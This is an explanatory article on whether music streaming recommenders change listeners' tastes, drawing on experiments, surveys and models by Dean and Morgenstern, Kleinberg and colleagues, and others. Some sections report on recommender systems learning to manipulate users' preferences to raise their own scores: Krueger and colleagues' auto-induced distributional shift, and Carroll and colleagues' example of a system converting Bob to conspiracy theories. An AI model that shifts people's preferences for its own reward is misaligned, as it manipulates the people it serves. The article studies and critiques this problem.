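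Ogle also told Stuff that playing a song within Discover Weekly didn't affect the next week's list, but saving the song and continuing to play it did. This limited the feedback loop, because a song didn't count as part of someone's taste until they came back to it.

### Lost favourites and safe bets

Bringing back old music can help listeners, because people forget songs they would enjoy and having access to 100 million tracks doesn't remind them. Spotify says that when it tested a feature that asks users to guess the first song they ever streamed on the service, the answer got the biggest reactions of anything in the feature, and that some people hadn't thought about the song in years. Repetition can also help with discovery. If interest in a new song takes several plays to peak, a service that plays it only once doesn't give listeners enough time to get to like it.

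Some listeners complain that services keep recommending songs they already play all the time. KQED quotes Anthony Sistilli, a TikTok creator who used Spotify's song radio to find music similar to a song he liked, but says it now gives him songs he has already saved. Samsun Knight, writing on cultural economics, thinks Spotify's recommendations have become more conservative and blames short experiments. A test lasting weeks or months can detect that people play familiar songs, but learning to appreciate an unfamiliar genre can take years. The argument is plausible, although it doesn't show how much more familiar music Spotify now recommends.

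Both views can be right, because they concern different songs. Suppose a service is choosing one song for Anna and has estimated the chance that she will play each option this month:

| | If recommended | If not recommended | Added by the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current favourite | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Forgotten favourite | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Unfamiliar song | 30% | 1% | 29 points |

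A ranker that maximises plays picks the current favourite. If it maximises the plays a recommendation adds, as Maystre and colleagues' formula for podcasts does, it ranks the forgotten favourite first and the unfamiliar song second. Methods that try to predict a person's next session, such as PISA and REACTA, are closer to the first ranker. Their predictions count as correct even when Anna was about to put the song on herself, and the base level gives its highest scores to songs she already plays constantly.

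Finding forgotten favourites is harder than this table suggests, because a listening log doesn't show why someone stopped playing a song. If Anna played a song 100 times and then stopped for eight years, she may have forgotten it, tired of it for good or come to associate it with a bad break-up. A service could learn something by playing her the song once, but a single skip wouldn't show which of these had happened.

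## Whether recommendations change taste itself

A log is also poor evidence of why somebody has started playing more of something. Suppose Anna played an hour of piano jazz a week last spring and now plays five. Autoplay may be serving more of it after her albums end. The service may have introduced her to Bill Evans, whom she would have enjoyed just as much a year ago. Or she may have come to enjoy piano jazz more. Her plays could look much the same in each case. Her taste has changed only if she enjoys the music more, and the induced preference shift is the part of that change that the service caused.

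### Offer, knowledge and liking

An experiment could tell these explanations apart. A service would recommend piano jazz to a random group of listeners for a few months and none to another group, then stop recommending it to anyone. Before and after, both groups would rate jazz recordings that the service never played them, without seeing the titles. The table shows how Anna, who got the recommendations, would compare with people who didn't.

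| What changed | Her jazz plays a month after the recommendations stop | Her ratings of jazz the service never played her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the service offers | The same | The same |
| What she knows of | Higher, because she now searches for Bill Evans | The same |
| What she likes | Higher | Higher |

Even in a randomised experiment, play counts alone can't show whether listeners have come to like a kind of music more or just know more of it, so listeners must also rate recordings. These should be recordings the service hasn't played them, because hearing a jazz song often can make people like that song more, through mere exposure, without changing how much they like jazz.

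Experiments on streaming services have mostly measured plays. When Spotify's podcast experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, which suggests that much of the effect came from what Spotify was offering.

### Taste that moves towards a song

Theorists avoid the measurement problem by assuming a rule for how liking changes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a person's taste by a vector p and each item by a vector q, all of length 1. The person's liking for an item is the inner product p · q. After each recommendation, taste becomes

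p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards items they already like, in proportion to how much they like them, and away from items they dislike.

Suppose Anna's taste is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for piano jazz and the second for punk. The service plays her a piano piece at (1, 0), and η is 0.1. Her liking for the piece is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.1 × 0.8 × (1, 0) to her taste, which gives (0.88, 0.6). Dividing by this vector's length, 1.065, gives (0.83, 0.56). If the service keeps playing the same piece, her taste converges to (1, 0).

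| Times played | Liking for the piano piece | Liking for punk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Anna has nearly lost her liking for punk, although she heard no punk in the meantime and nothing that put her off it. This happens because of the rescaling, without which her liking for punk would stay at 0.60 however much jazz she heard. Real people may well be able to start liking one kind of music without going off another, so part of the narrowing that the model predicts is built into its assumptions.

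In this model, the service can change a listener's taste even if its estimate of that taste is perfect, whereas Clara's taste stayed fixed and the estimate went wrong. The service doesn't need to choose songs well to do this. With η at 0.1, Anna's liking for a song would rise from 0.1 to 0.9 after 32 plays. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising liking is almost trivial in this model, because repeatedly playing any one song with a positive starting score eventually works. They also describe *mode collapse*, in which people with slightly different tastes all converge on the nearest available item and lose the differences between them.

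Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider another goal, keeping a person's taste close to where it began. Always playing the song nearest to Anna's taste fails, because repetition pulls her towards that song, but a random mixture can work. A song at (0.28, 0.96) lies as far from her taste on the punk side as the piano piece does on the jazz side, and she likes both at 0.8. If the service picks between them with equal probability, the two pulls cancel out on average. Dean and Morgenstern proved that such mixtures keep taste near its starting point with high probability if the catalogue contains suitable items and people become less impressionable over time. If people don't become less impressionable, their taste keeps fluctuating. The service also has to know the person's starting taste, and every song it plays to find out may shift that taste a little.

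The paper contains no data from listeners. Its rule also leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge would have the opposite effect. If liking for a song rises and then falls with repeated plays, as some evidence on new albums suggests, playing Anna the same piano piece over and over would eventually make her tire of it.

### Taste that keeps ahead of the estimate

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, combine changing taste with a matrix factorisation system that keeps learning. The system gives each item a score, positive for a predicted like and negative otherwise, and converts it into a probability that the person will like the item. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that people always react a little more strongly than the system predicts, liking positively scored items more often and negatively scored ones less often.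 The gap is widest at moderate scores, because firm opinions have less room to strengthen.

At the sensitivity Kalimeris and colleagues use in many of their simulations, an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted 62% chance of being liked, but the true chance is 79%. At a score of 2, the figures are 88% and 89%. The system learns from the 79% and raises the item's score, and by assumption the person's liking then rises above the prediction again. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if this continues and the items differ enough from one another, the system and the user never settle into a stable balance.

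They also ran simulations that started from real ratings, including 50 Yahoo users' ratings of 982 songs. Over 750 rounds, a simulated listener became increasingly certain to like some songs and to reject the rest. This happened faster when the recommender concentrated on its highest-scoring items.

The study used real ratings but did not observe the drift in real listeners or measure whether they behave as it assumes. The result depends heavily on the assumed gap between predicted and actual liking, which is large at 17 percentage points.

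Kalimeris and colleagues tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommendations. For three weeks, they reduced the scores of mildly sexual videos by 90% for some users who had been seeing a lot of them. Each group in the test had 37,000 people. Those with the reduced scores saw progressively fewer such videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that, by Facebook's own measure, the users were better off with fewer of these videos. It is not much evidence about their taste, because a lower score changes what Facebook offers even if users' interests stay the same.

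### Why a service might gain by changing its listeners

Suppose a service plays Anna one song a day for 60 days and gets a point for each song she finishes. If it picks from her present mix of punk and jazz, she finishes 60% of the songs, for an expected total of 36 points. If it plays only quiet piano, she finishes 50% for the first ten days, comes to prefer piano, and finishes 80% from then on, for an expected total of 5 + 40 = 45. A system that maximises only today's score would never pick piano at the start, because 50% is lower than 60%. A system that maximises the 60-day total would pick it once its data showed that listeners change in this way, even if nobody at the company intended to change their taste.

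Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, analyse this problem for systems that predict clicks. A recommender can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Users can become more predictable as a group because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave. If Anna, whose choices were hard to predict, cancelled her subscription out of boredom, the service's average accuracy might rise even though nobody's taste had changed.

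A system can have an incentive to change users without being affected by it, as long as training never rewards the system for the later results of its choices. Krueger and colleagues warn that engineers can remove this protection by accident. They tested *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a system at once and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Even if each copy learns only from immediate results, this selection favours copies whose earlier choices made later predictions easier.

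In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training produced programs that guessed zero. Population-based training, which trains several copies of a program and replaces the weaker ones with the stronger ones, could produce programs that guessed high, which made the next round easier. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation was built so that interests could drift, so the result doesn't show how easily real people's interests move. Rotating the copies among different sets of users fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

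Spotify's 60-day podcast ranker is much simpler than the systems Krueger and colleagues worry about, since it assumes that recommending a podcast affects future listening only to that podcast. It therefore can't select recommendations in order to change a listener's broader taste. But it still favors shows that people keep returning to, whether those shows suited their existing taste or changed it.

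### Estimating and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before launching it. The method starts with logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they picked. A neural network estimates a person's current preferences from their history. An assumed rule converts this estimate into a probability of picking each item on the next list, and training improves the estimates by comparing these probabilities with the real choices.

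The network can then simulate the new recommender. It estimates Anna's preferences, draws a choice from the list the new recommender would show her, adds that choice to her history and repeats. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures for her taste.

To judge those futures, Carroll and colleagues compare them with two versions of Anna that they consider fairly safe. One keeps her starting preferences. The other has the preferences she would develop if the service showed her random items, which they call *natural preference shifts*. They then train the recommender to maximise the sum of three values:

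value to Anna as she becomes + value to Anna as she was + value to Anna after natural drift

A recommender that turns a punk fan into a devoted piano listener might do well on the first part of this sum, but it loses points if she would have disliked the music before her taste changed.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, whose preferences tend to move towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. This table shows the average value of the recommendations over ten steps, in arbitrary units.

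| Recommender | By users' current preferences | By their starting preferences | By their natural preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises the long-term total | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the long-term total, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender scored best when judged by users' preferences at the time, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their starting preferences. The penalty fixed most of this problem, but the recommendations lost about 30% of their value as judged by current preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might disagree. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on a model learned from logs, without direct access to the simulated users.

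They chose a setting in which changing users' preferences would improve the recommender's results, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The method also needs a correct rule for how preferences lead to choices, which is hard to find for music. A network trained on song plays could mistake a change in Anna's evening routine for a change in her taste.

The random baseline is questionable for music too. Without a recommender, Anna would hear what her friends play and what she already owns, not random selections from 100 million tracks. The penalty also doesn't distinguish manipulation from education. If good recommendations teach her to love opera, they may still score badly by her earlier taste. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes, because they think it safer to err in that direction.

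### What people will pay for a song

Experiments have found that recommendations can affect how people value music, at least briefly. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments in which people named a price for digital songs. The participants were 169 college students in total, according to the researchers' account, which Low (2018) reposted.

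In the first experiment, the researchers put random star ratings beside some songs, and each student believed that a recommender had predicted the ratings from the student's own preferences. In the second, the researchers used a real recommender's predictions but raised or lowered some of them. In both experiments, students offered to pay more for songs with higher ratings.

In the third experiment, students had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price, because those who didn't know a song could reasonably have used its rating as information. The ratings still affected what they offered. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review their own and others' work in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, and put the effect at almost 20% for each extra star. The Carlson School of Management's *Shawn Curley*, a page about one of the researchers, gives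 10–15%. At the higher figure, a student who would pay 50 cents for a song with three stars would pay nearly 60 cents if it had four.

Predicted ratings also influence how people rate something after they have finished watching or listening. In experiments with songs, films, TV shows and jokes, raising the displayed prediction by one star raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars. A service that learns from those ratings would overestimate how accurate its predictions are.

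It isn't clear that the students' taste changed. They may have enjoyed the songs more, or they may have deferred to ratings that seemed tailored to them. Testing whether they played the songs more a month later, without star ratings on display, would help settle this, but Adomavicius and colleagues say that researchers have rarely checked whether the effect lasts even a day.

The result also applies less directly to streaming than it first appears. Recommendation lists that displayed predicted scores affected people's ratings, but lists without scores had no detectable effect. Discover Weekly and Autoplay play songs without showing listeners a score to copy.

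### Four weeks of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to measuring a lasting change. They recruited 110 Spotify users in Italy, Spain and Portugal. They excluded anyone who said they listened to electronic music very often, though about a quarter of the participants said they listened to it often. The study lasted 12 weeks. Participants heard a three-minute mix of electronic tracks every weekday during the middle four weeks, and no mixes during the four weeks before or after. One group heard only trance, while the other heard a different electronic genre every day, 20 in all.

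The researchers asked participants whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each participant's openness score was the number of yeses, from 0 to 5. Ninety-four people gave enough responses to analyse.

Openness rose by the end of the listening period, but a month later it was no longer significantly above its starting level. The share of people open to at least an hour a week rose from 73% to 86% in the group that heard varied genres and from 76% to 82% in the group that heard trance. The difference between the groups wasn't significant. The median score was already 4 out of 5 at the start, so many participants had little room to become more open.

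Even the temporary rise is hard to attribute to the music, because the study had no comparison group that didn't hear electronic music. It ran from May to July, when people may feel more like dancing anyway. Answering the same questions six times could also have affected participants' answers.

Other results suggest that people's knowledge changed more than their liking. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the listening sessions, only about half did, while opinion in the trance group hardly changed. A timed test also measured how readily participants associated the names of electronic genres with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their associations became slightly more neutral, not more positive.

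After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, but they weren't paid for the extra time. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group. Yet the varied group tended to rate the mixes lower, and some people opened the playlists even after mixes that their group mostly disliked. A service that judged these recommendations by immediate liking would choose trance, although the varied music made people more curious.

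Liang and Willemsen (2022) studied nudges towards unfamiliar genres over several weeks. Porcaro and colleagues cite this work as evidence that design choices, such as putting distant genres at the top of a list, can encourage exploration in the short and long term. This suggests a lasting effect on behaviour, but people can keep exploring a genre without growing to like it.

Research on other media hasn't settled the matter either. Chapman and Abraham (2025), in *Because You Watched*, looked at how streaming services influence people's choices of films and TV, and found too little evidence for a systematic review. They do describe a theory that people adjust their preferences to fit their choices, so that repeatedly choosing an option entrenches the preference for it. This would make lasting effects more likely. If the theory is true of music, a service could change Anna's taste just by making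 one choice easier than another.

### Drift without a recommender

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to recommendation. *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration* (2024) followed 44,794 Deezer users in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. For each month, the researchers measured the cosine distance between each user's taste vector for that month and their vector for the previous six months.

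The further people travelled from their home city, the more their listening differed from usual. It also moved towards the music popular at their destination, especially if that differed a lot from the music popular at home. Some of this change lasted after the trip, and the lasting effect grew with the distance travelled, up to a point. The researchers' checks suggest that the pattern doesn't arise simply because people who like novelty both travel more and explore more music.

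Staying at home had a similar effect when it broke people's routines. South Africa imposed a strict 21-day lockdown in March 2020, while Australia never had a complete national one. Trends in musical exploration were parallel in the two countries before the lockdown, but afterwards exploration rose in South Africa relative to Australia. Across the countries in the study, listening during lockdowns moved away from the global average and towards regional music.

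These are changes in plays, so, as with Anna's piano jazz, it's unclear whether taste changed too. A Londoner in Rio might play more samba because they hear it in every bar, have learned some singers' names, or have come to love the music. Deezer also deliberately promotes regional music, so its suggestions may have contributed. Still, the travel result shows how much listening can change while the recommender stays the same. A new job, a new partner or a baby might disrupt routines just as much, though the study didn't look at them. Age may matter too, since Deezer users in their late twenties tend to listen most broadly.

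Tastes drift even without recommendations, so the direction of a change matters as much as its size. Suppose Anna's taste is an angle, with jazz at 0 degrees and punk at 90, and she starts at 40. Without recommendations, she would have drifted to 50 over a year, perhaps because of new friends. With recommendations, she drifts to 30. Her taste moves 10 degrees either way, so a study that measured only the size of the drift would find no effect, even though the recommendations left her taste 20 degrees from where it would have been.

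## When what people play differs from what they would endorse

If recommendations moved Anna's taste towards jazz, she might be grateful for the change. To judge whether they harmed her, we need to know what she would endorse on reflection, and a streaming service has little evidence of that besides her plays.

### The case for trusting plays

Economists use the term *revealed preference* for the idea that people's choices show what they want. There are good reasons to apply it to music. When Anna plays one song, she gives up playing another, but she gives up nothing by ticking a survey box that makes her seem more adventurous than she is. She also knows how tired she is and what mood she's in, and researchers don't. And she gets thousands of chances to correct a mistake. If a playlist disappoints her, she can play something else the next day, and if the whole service does, she can cancel.

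This argument is strongest for deliberate choices and weakest for habits and impulses. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour would refill the bowl, but the guest may hope the host will move it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would be much safer. Kleinberg and his colleagues also cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. If hours of use were a good measure of benefit, quitting should have made people worse off.

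### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and wants the next one, while the reflective self thinks ahead and considers what else the person could be doing. Things go wrong in the model even though the platform aims to make its users well off, because it observes only how long they stay and not how much they benefit.

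Suppose each song Anna plays takes the place of something worth 1 to her, such as sleep, conversation or a better record. A ranker that maximises plays will pick ten songs worth 0.8 each over four songs worth 1.5 each, even though the ten leave her 2 worse off and the four would leave her 2 better off.

The full model explains how she could end up playing songs she would rather not. After each song, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further songs are worth nothing to her, but she can't always stop. With probability p, each song hooks the impulsive self, and she plays another without thinking about it. If v is the average value of a song while she still wants to listen and W is the value of what it displaces, then for a session that she starts:

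expected songs = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the songs she wanted, and the second covers the ones she played because she was hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The table uses v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.75.

| Moreishness (p) | Songs she wanted | Extra songs | Total plays | Benefit |
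| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. It foresees that she would play 6.3 songs and lose 0.3 overall, so she stays away. The service's engagement rises steadily as the content gets more moreish, peaks at the point where she gets nothing out of the session, and then falls to zero when she goes "cold turkey".

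The service couldn't detect this problem from session length alone. If better music raised q to 0.8, with no moreishness, Anna would also play five songs, but her benefit would be 2.5 instead of 1.

More moreish music can be better for her, because catchy songs may also be better songs. Suppose every increase of 0.1 in p adds 0.1 to the value of a song. Her benefit then rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, so a service that increases engagement within that range is helping her. Beyond that her benefit falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.84, when she plays more than nine songs.

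The model fits some kinds of listening better than others. Scrolling through posts takes up a person's attention, but Anna can listen to music while washing up, so a few unwanted Autoplay songs may do her very little harm. They matter more if they displace music she would have preferred, or keep her awake.

I also question Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Someone who plays an embarrassing pop hit eleven times in a row might enjoy every play, and her objection on reflection might just be snobbery.

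### What listeners say they want

Surveys are another way to find out what people want, and researchers have linked some surveys to listening histories. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) studied 4,070 Deezer users who had rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that unfamiliar musical styles intrigued them and that they wanted to find out more. About 38% agreed and 24% disagreed.

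The researchers sorted songs into 128 clusters, roughly genres, based on the playlists people put them in. They took each user's first six months of listening in 2022 as a baseline and counted how many new clusters the user played in the following week. People who answered 4 played about 8.5 new clusters, compared with about 7 for people who answered 1. The correlation between answers and new clusters was only 0.06, so the answers accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The answers correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.19, with how evenly people had spread their listening over clusters in the first six months.

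One question and one week of listening are both noisy measures, which weakens any correlation between them, so the result doesn't show that people who call themselves curious are flattering themselves. Moscati and colleagues also left out songs that a user played only once during the year, and songs with fewer than ten listeners in the sample. Someone who tried fifty obscure records and replayed none of them would not appear to be exploring. The result does show that a service couldn't reliably predict a listener's answer to the question by counting new genres for a week.

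Shakespeare and Roth compared how much novelty French Deezer users wanted from the algorithm, how much it offered them and how much they chose to play. Users commonly said they wanted a balance, but they chose less novelty than the algorithm offered. This suggests that some of the narrowing people blame on algorithms comes from listeners' own choices.

These choices can still be consistent with what people say they want. Suppose Anna wants half her music to be new, and the service offers her ten familiar songs and ten new ones. She likes eight of the familiar songs but only four of the new ones, because the service has less information about how she will react to new songs. If she plays only the songs she likes, a third of her plays are new, even though she still wants half. To give her an even mix of songs she likes, the service would have to offer two new songs for every familiar one. If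 it instead treated her skips as a sign that she wants less novelty, it would offer her fewer new songs.

Interviews can show how much thought goes into such choices. Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italians aged 20 to 48 for *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* between September and November 2023. Each interview lasted 12 to 26 minutes and started from a single open question. They then looked for emotionally charged words that tended to occur together. They found that people often used music platforms out of routine, had little critical understanding of how recommendations work and felt detached from the process. One participant, though, described recommendations as a very useful way to find bands similar to ones they already knew.

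If people play music out of routine, their plays are weaker evidence of what they would endorse. But Porcaro and Monaldi say their findings may not apply to Italian listeners in general. In their opening question, they also told participants that many studies highlight how recommendations influence listening preferences, which may have shaped the answers.

People can also disagree with a summary of their own plays. For *An algorithmic event*, Annabell and Rasmussen (2026) held five workshops with university students about Spotify Wrapped, the yearly summary of a user's listening. Students' reactions ranged from enjoying the personalisation to criticising the data collection, and the researchers identified the "limits of the Wrapped self" as one theme.

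### A measured gap on social media

The clearest measurement of a gap between engagement and stated preference comes from Twitter, now X. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in a single random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

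In Twitter's own randomised tests, people had spent more time on the site when the algorithm selected their tweets than when tweets appeared in chronological order. Yet participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher, a very small difference, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

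Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of the roughly twenty they had seen. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but no less towards opponents. Giving people what they say they want can therefore narrow what they see. With only twenty tweets to choose from, the researchers couldn't test whether people would welcome more civil tweets from their opponents.

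In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held. As the title indicates, they attribute the mismatch to conflicts between values in what people engage with.

The gap is probably smaller in music. Twitter's algorithm did worst on political tweets, and few songs provoke arguments. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) explains that social media companies depend on attention because they sell advertising. A music subscriber pays the same fee for ten hours a month as for a hundred, so the service gains less from an hour she regrets. The company still wants her to form a habit, though, and it shows advertisements to people who use the free version.

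The gap may also take a different form in music, where a listener is more likely to regret a year of letting Autoplay run when she had meant to explore than an evening of furious arguments. Asking her about individual songs, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets, could miss this regret, because she may like every song and still wish the year had been more varied.

### Judging by whether people come back

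In the two-selves model, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but only the reflective self can start one. Return visits should therefore say more about benefit than session length does. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build a recommender on a similar idea. ("System 2" is a psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking, and "System 1" for fast, automatic thinking.)

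They use a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Here the events are a person's uses of the platform. Each use can bring the person back through an impulse that fades quickly or through real usefulness, whose effect lasts longer. The model estimates the two effects from when people return, and the recommender then favours content with the lasting effect.

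Suppose a playlist of viral hits raises the chance that Anna opens the app the next day by 30 percentage points, and this effect halves every day. A playlist of songs she comes to love raises the chance by only 10 points, but the effect takes 30 days to halve. By the third day, the second playlist has the larger effect, at 9.5 points against 7.5. A service that measured only next-day visits would choose the viral hits, even though they produce about 0.6 extra visits in the long run, compared with 4.4 for the second playlist.

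Agarwal and colleagues showed mathematically that the two effects can be separated if people behave as the model assumes, and they tested the method on synthetic data. The method's weak point is its assumption that impulses fade quickly. A habit such as smoking can last for years without the person endorsing it. People may also return to a music service because their playlists are there, whatever they think of its recommendations. Spotify's 60-day podcast ranker has the same weakness.

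Returning to a particular song is more informative than returning to an app, especially if the listener chooses to play it. Moreau, Viotto da Cruz and Wikström (2025), in *Consumer satisfaction with new content discovery through algorithmic and human recommendations*, followed 9,778 paying subscribers to a large European music service who found 4,136 different new songs through algorithms or human-made playlists. The researchers measured how well a song suited someone by how often that person later played it without a recommendation. By this measure, algorithms generally did better, particularly for songs by lesser-known artists, but human recommendations did better when the artist was new to the listener.

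This test would ignore the Autoplay songs that Anna let run because her hands were wet, unless she later went looking for them. But it would favour songs that suit frequent replay. She might play a catchy single thirty times and a requiem once a year, yet be gladder to have found the requiem.

### Whose judgement counts when taste changes

All these methods assume that Anna has one set of preferences to discover. But if her taste changes, she may judge the service differently than she would have before. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given time as a state, and the same recommendation can have a different value in each state. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

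In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later showing at +100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment breaks even after two showings and comes out ahead after three, so it converts him.

Most people would object to that. But suppose the system shows him opera instead, with the same numbers. He hates the first evening and then loves opera for the rest of his life. Now the influence looks more like education. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story can change our intuitions while the mathematics stays the same, so a formula based only on the numbers can't always identify the right answer.

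They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences or make the later self miserable |
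| The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people develop further than they would have alone |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the development of their preferences unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at the next moment only | It can still reward harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
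| Every version the person could become, with a veto for each | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

In the last answer, their own proposal, a policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every possible version of the person thinks it at least as good as having no system. This test protects Bob from conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out most musical education. If Anna would rather hear punk tonight, playing her a single aria fails the test, even if she would later be delighted to have heard it.

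Samsun Knight's work strengthens the case for the later self's preferences. He builds on the economists Becker and Murphy, who argued in 1988 that exposure to something can increase people's future enjoyment of it, which they called "beneficial addiction". Knight's main example, reported in PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, is hip-hop, which sounded abrasive to many people who were used to rock. He argues that if Spotify had been as dominant in the 1980s as it is now, these listeners' first reactions would have pushed hip-hop far down the rankings. The risk of missing out seems greatest for listeners who needed time to like it. Hip-hop also had enthusiastic early fans, and a personalised service might have found more of them.

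However, a listener's later gratitude is weaker evidence than it looks. If a service leads Anna to jazz, she may be grateful, but she might have been just as grateful if it had led her to metal. People tend to approve of the tastes they have, so her later approval can't show that the service picked the better direction. Her earlier self was biased towards punk in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule will solve this problem, but they point out that people help one another without one. A friend who lends Anna an opera recording does nothing sinister, because Anna risks little, knows what the friend is trying to do, and can give the record back. A service that occasionally offered her an aria could meet the same conditions, but one that quietly removed punk from her recommendations for a year would not.

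### Paternalism and wishful answers

If a service gives Anna less of the music she chooses and more of what it thinks she should want, she can fairly accuse it of *paternalism*, or overriding her choices for her own good. The company's idea of what she should want might also serve its own interests. For instance, it could decide that, on reflection, she would love the music that is cheapest to license.

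Ranking by engagement doesn't avoid the issue, because somebody still has to choose the weights, and some institutions accept this openly. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that designers should criticise existing systems, then work out how things ought to be, before designing new ones. It adds that the right answer depends on the domain. A public broadcaster with a duty to support culture may have good reason to promote unfamiliar music, but someone who subscribes to a service just to play the music they choose hasn't asked it to broaden their taste.

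The charge of paternalism is weaker when the service follows a wish the listener has stated. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes a recognised need for recommenders that support "self-actualization", which means helping people develop tastes beyond their current ones. Someone who asks for help getting into opera has consented to hearing some music she won't enjoy at first.

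But stated wishes can be aspirational. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became. Anna, who wishes to love opera, may likewise care more about being the kind of person who listens to it than about hearing it.

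Suppose a listener asks for more opera and then skips nearly all of it. She may be too tired in the evenings for music she does value, the service may have picked the wrong operas, or she may have found out that she doesn't like opera. Her request and her skips look the same in all three cases. It would be more informative to ask her a month later whether she was glad to have heard the few arias she finished, although her taste may have changed a little by then.

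## What listeners and designers can change

If Anna wants more opera, she can now type that into Spotify. She can also exclude some of her plays from her taste profile. Engineers can change the feedback loop by adjusting how the service ranks songs, and companies and governments can change what listeners get by default.

### Keeping plays out of the profile

In 2019, an engineer at Spotify kept finding sleepy piano music in Discover Weekly. During the day, the engineer played funk, dance music and West African songs, but more than 30% of their listening was music to fall asleep to. *Exclude from Your Taste Profile*, a post on Spotify's engineering blog, describes how the engineer and some colleagues built a fix over the next three years. Other employees had the same trouble with children's songs, workout music and lofi beats. The team also found millions of Spotify users with similar habits,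 who used recommendations less than others did.

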